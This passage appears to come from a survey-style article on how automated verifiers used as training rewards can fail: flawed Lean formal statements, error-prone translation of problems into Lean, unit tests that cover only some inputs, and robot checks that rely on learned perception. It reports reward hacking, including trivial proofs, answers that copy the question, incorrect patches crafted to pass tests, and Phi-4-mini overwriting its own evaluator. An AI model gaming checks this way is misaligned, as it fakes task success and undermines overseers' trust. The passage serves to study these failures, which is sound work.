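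In the Xena post, Buzzard counts about 38 of 290 OpenAI results whose Lean code doesn't state the paper's main theorem. One paper claims to settle Lech's conjecture, a question in algebra from 1960, but its code proves only a corollary. OpenAI never claimed otherwise, but a reader who knew only that Lean had accepted the code could easily assume that Lean had checked the main theorem.

Ammanamanchi and colleagues looked for such errors in five benchmarks used to test AI provers. Across 13 versions with about 10,000 problems, their automated checks raised 4,833 warnings. In 398 cases, the check also produced a certificate that the statement was unprovable or trivially true. These counts don't give an error rate, because the versions overlap and 208 of the certified cases come from a single benchmark. Many warnings concern Lean's arithmetic conventions. Division by zero gives 0, and so does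 2 − 3 in the natural numbers, so (2 − 3) + 3 equals 3.

These errors can raise or lower scores. Two provers solved none of 20 problems with unprovable statements. After Ammanamanchi and colleagues corrected the statements, one prover solved three and the other solved two. A policy rewarded for proving such flawed statements would learn nothing from the unprovable ones and would be rewarded for trivial proofs of the weak ones.

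Language models are of limited help in finding the errors. On 92 problems chosen largely for their known faults, GPT-5.2 detected 91% of the errors, but only 24% of its warnings were correct. A developer could use it to decide which problems to read first, but would still have to check them by hand.

Even a formal statement that faithfully captures a problem may allow an unhelpful answer. *Beyond Theorem Proving* (Liu, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) considers the task "calculate the limit of 2/n as n grows". The answer "the limit of 2/n as n grows" is formally valid because it equals 0, the correct value. A policy could earn full reward by copying the question, unless the developer also restricts the form of the answer.

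### When a model writes the statement

Writing formal statements by hand is slow, so developers often have a language model write them. *JURY-RL* (Chen, Fu and colleagues, 2026) uses this approach to train policies without an answer key. The policy writes eight answers to a problem, and the most common one becomes the candidate. The system then translates the problem and the candidate into Lean, checks the translation for consistency and searches for a proof. If Lean accepts a proof, every answer that matches the candidate earns a reward.

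On the training problems, 84.5% of the answers that passed were correct, compared with 75.9% for a language model judge. The other 15.5% were wrong even though Lean had accepted a proof for each. Chen and colleagues trace these errors to the translation and consistency checks rather than the prover. Training Qwen2.5-7B on these verdicts still gave an average score of 43.9% over nine benchmarks, the same as training it with true answers.

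If no proof turns up, the candidate may be wrong, or the translation or proof search may have failed, so the system has in effect abstained. The average score was 34.2% when Chen and colleagues still rewarded the majority answer in these cases, 43.2% when they gave no reward, and 43.9% under their own rule, which slightly penalises the majority answer and favours whichever of the other answers has the most support.

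That rule can reward wrong answers when the majority is right. Suppose five of eight answers to the school problem are 100, two are 81 and one is 90, and the translation fails. The two answers of 81 then get an advantage A of about +1.2, while the five correct answers get almost zero. One failed translation would therefore train the policy to drop the last odd number.

The translator is a learned component, so it can also suffer from support mismatch. Its training data take the place of P, and its accuracy on unfamiliar text is not guaranteed. How much this matters depends on what it translates. Chen and colleagues' translator receives only the problem and the final answer, so a new reasoning strategy can't cause translation errors, although a new way of writing the answer might. But their system doesn't check the reasoning.

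Translating whole proofs would expose the translator to every new strategy. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier–Stokes Lost in Translation*, warn that an AI system can change an argument until Lean accepts it. The translator might silently repair a miscounted tile argument, like the earlier `range(1, 10)` example, and the policy would be rewarded for the miscount. They argue that OpenAI's formal proof about the Navier–Stokes equations of fluid flow doesn't correspond to the written one. Their objection concerns the written argument. If the formal statement is faithful, Lean's proof establishes the theorem by whatever route it takes.

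Bastounis and colleagues also prove that resolving the ambiguities of mathematical prose is, in general, harder than deciding whether an arbitrary computer program will stop, which no algorithm can do. This is a worst-case result, like the impossibility theorems for learned verifiers, so mathematicians can still agree on what a particular short statement means.

A developer can remove the translator from training by having people check the formal statements beforehand and requiring the policy to write its proofs in Lean. Chen and colleagues trained on 7,500 problems and generated 1,024 answers per step, so the answers outnumbered the problems after eight steps. Checking 7,500 statements would take a lot of expert time, but it would only have to be done once, because the checked statements would remain valid however the policy changed.

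### Tests that cover only some inputs

Unit tests run a program on chosen inputs and compare its outputs with the expected ones. Suppose a developer asks for a function that adds the first n odd numbers, then tests it at n = 1, 5 and 10. A program that returns n² is correct and passes, even if its method is new to everyone involved. A program that returns 1, 25 and 100 for those inputs and 0 for everything else also passes. The tests apply the same rule to familiar and unfamiliar programs, but they check only three inputs.

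Such gaps are common in practice. Gupta and Joshi cite an audit of SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark in which models repair real software. An automated attacker tried to get patches known to be incorrect past the tests. It succeeded on 18.4% of the sampled tasks in a single attempt and on 28.5% with repeated attempts, and on at least 25% of tasks in R2E-Gym, another coding collection. These numbers come from a deliberate search, and an ordinary policy may write such patches much less often, although reinforcement learning is also a search for outputs that pass the tests.

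Adding tests helps catch incorrect programs. An 80-fold expansion of the tests for HumanEval, a set of short programming problems, lowered models' measured success rates by as much as 28.9%. But the new tests must be correct. In the SWE-bench audit, tests written by language models to fill the gaps were defective 61.9% of the time and rejected the correct reference patch.

Random tests can give a guarantee that holds for any program. If a program fails on at least 1% of inputs, 300 random inputs will include one on which it fails with a probability of at least 95%. The developer must draw the inputs after the policy has written the program, and must know the correct outputs. Support mismatch then applies to the inputs instead of the programs, because a program may still fail on inputs that the random generator never produces.

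Tests don't help if the policy can edit them. Gupta and Joshi describe a study in which Phi-4-mini, a small language model, could overwrite the program that evaluated it. By the end, it overwrote the program in 99.9% of its attempts and solved only 1.2% of the problems.

### Robots and the limits of written rules

For physical tasks, an exact check usually exists only in simulation. A written rule can decide whether a simulated robot has put a cup on a plate because the physics engine tracks the exact position of both. *No Free Checker* describes a system that used the simulator's success check as its only reward. Its policy began with a single demonstration per task and reached near-perfect performance.

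A real robot has to estimate those positions from sensors such as cameras. The rule can stay the same, but its inputs become predictions. Suppose the rule accepts a cup within 2 cm of the plate's centre, and a perception model learned to locate cups from photographs of upright ones. If the policy starts to leave cups on their sides, the model's position estimates may be off by 10 cm. The rule would then accept failures and reject successes. Developers often skip the written rule, and pretrained models that judge images directly have become the default on real robots.

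Some systems have a model write the rule as well. Code-as-Monitor generates a program to detect violations while the robot works, and tests beforehand that the program runs. It does not test whether the program checks what the task requires, so the two can differ, just as a formal statement can differ from its intended meaning.

Safety proofs for robots can also depend on learned components. One family of methods computes all the states a robot could reach while following a plan, then rejects the plan if the robot would touch an obstacle in any of them. The computation covers every plan of the given form, including ones nobody has tried. When the robot estimates its state from images, the proof also needs a limit on the perception model's error. In the version the survey describes, that limit holds with high probability only in a region near the training data. If a policy takes the robot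 outside this region, the guarantee no longer holds, even if the geometry is correct.
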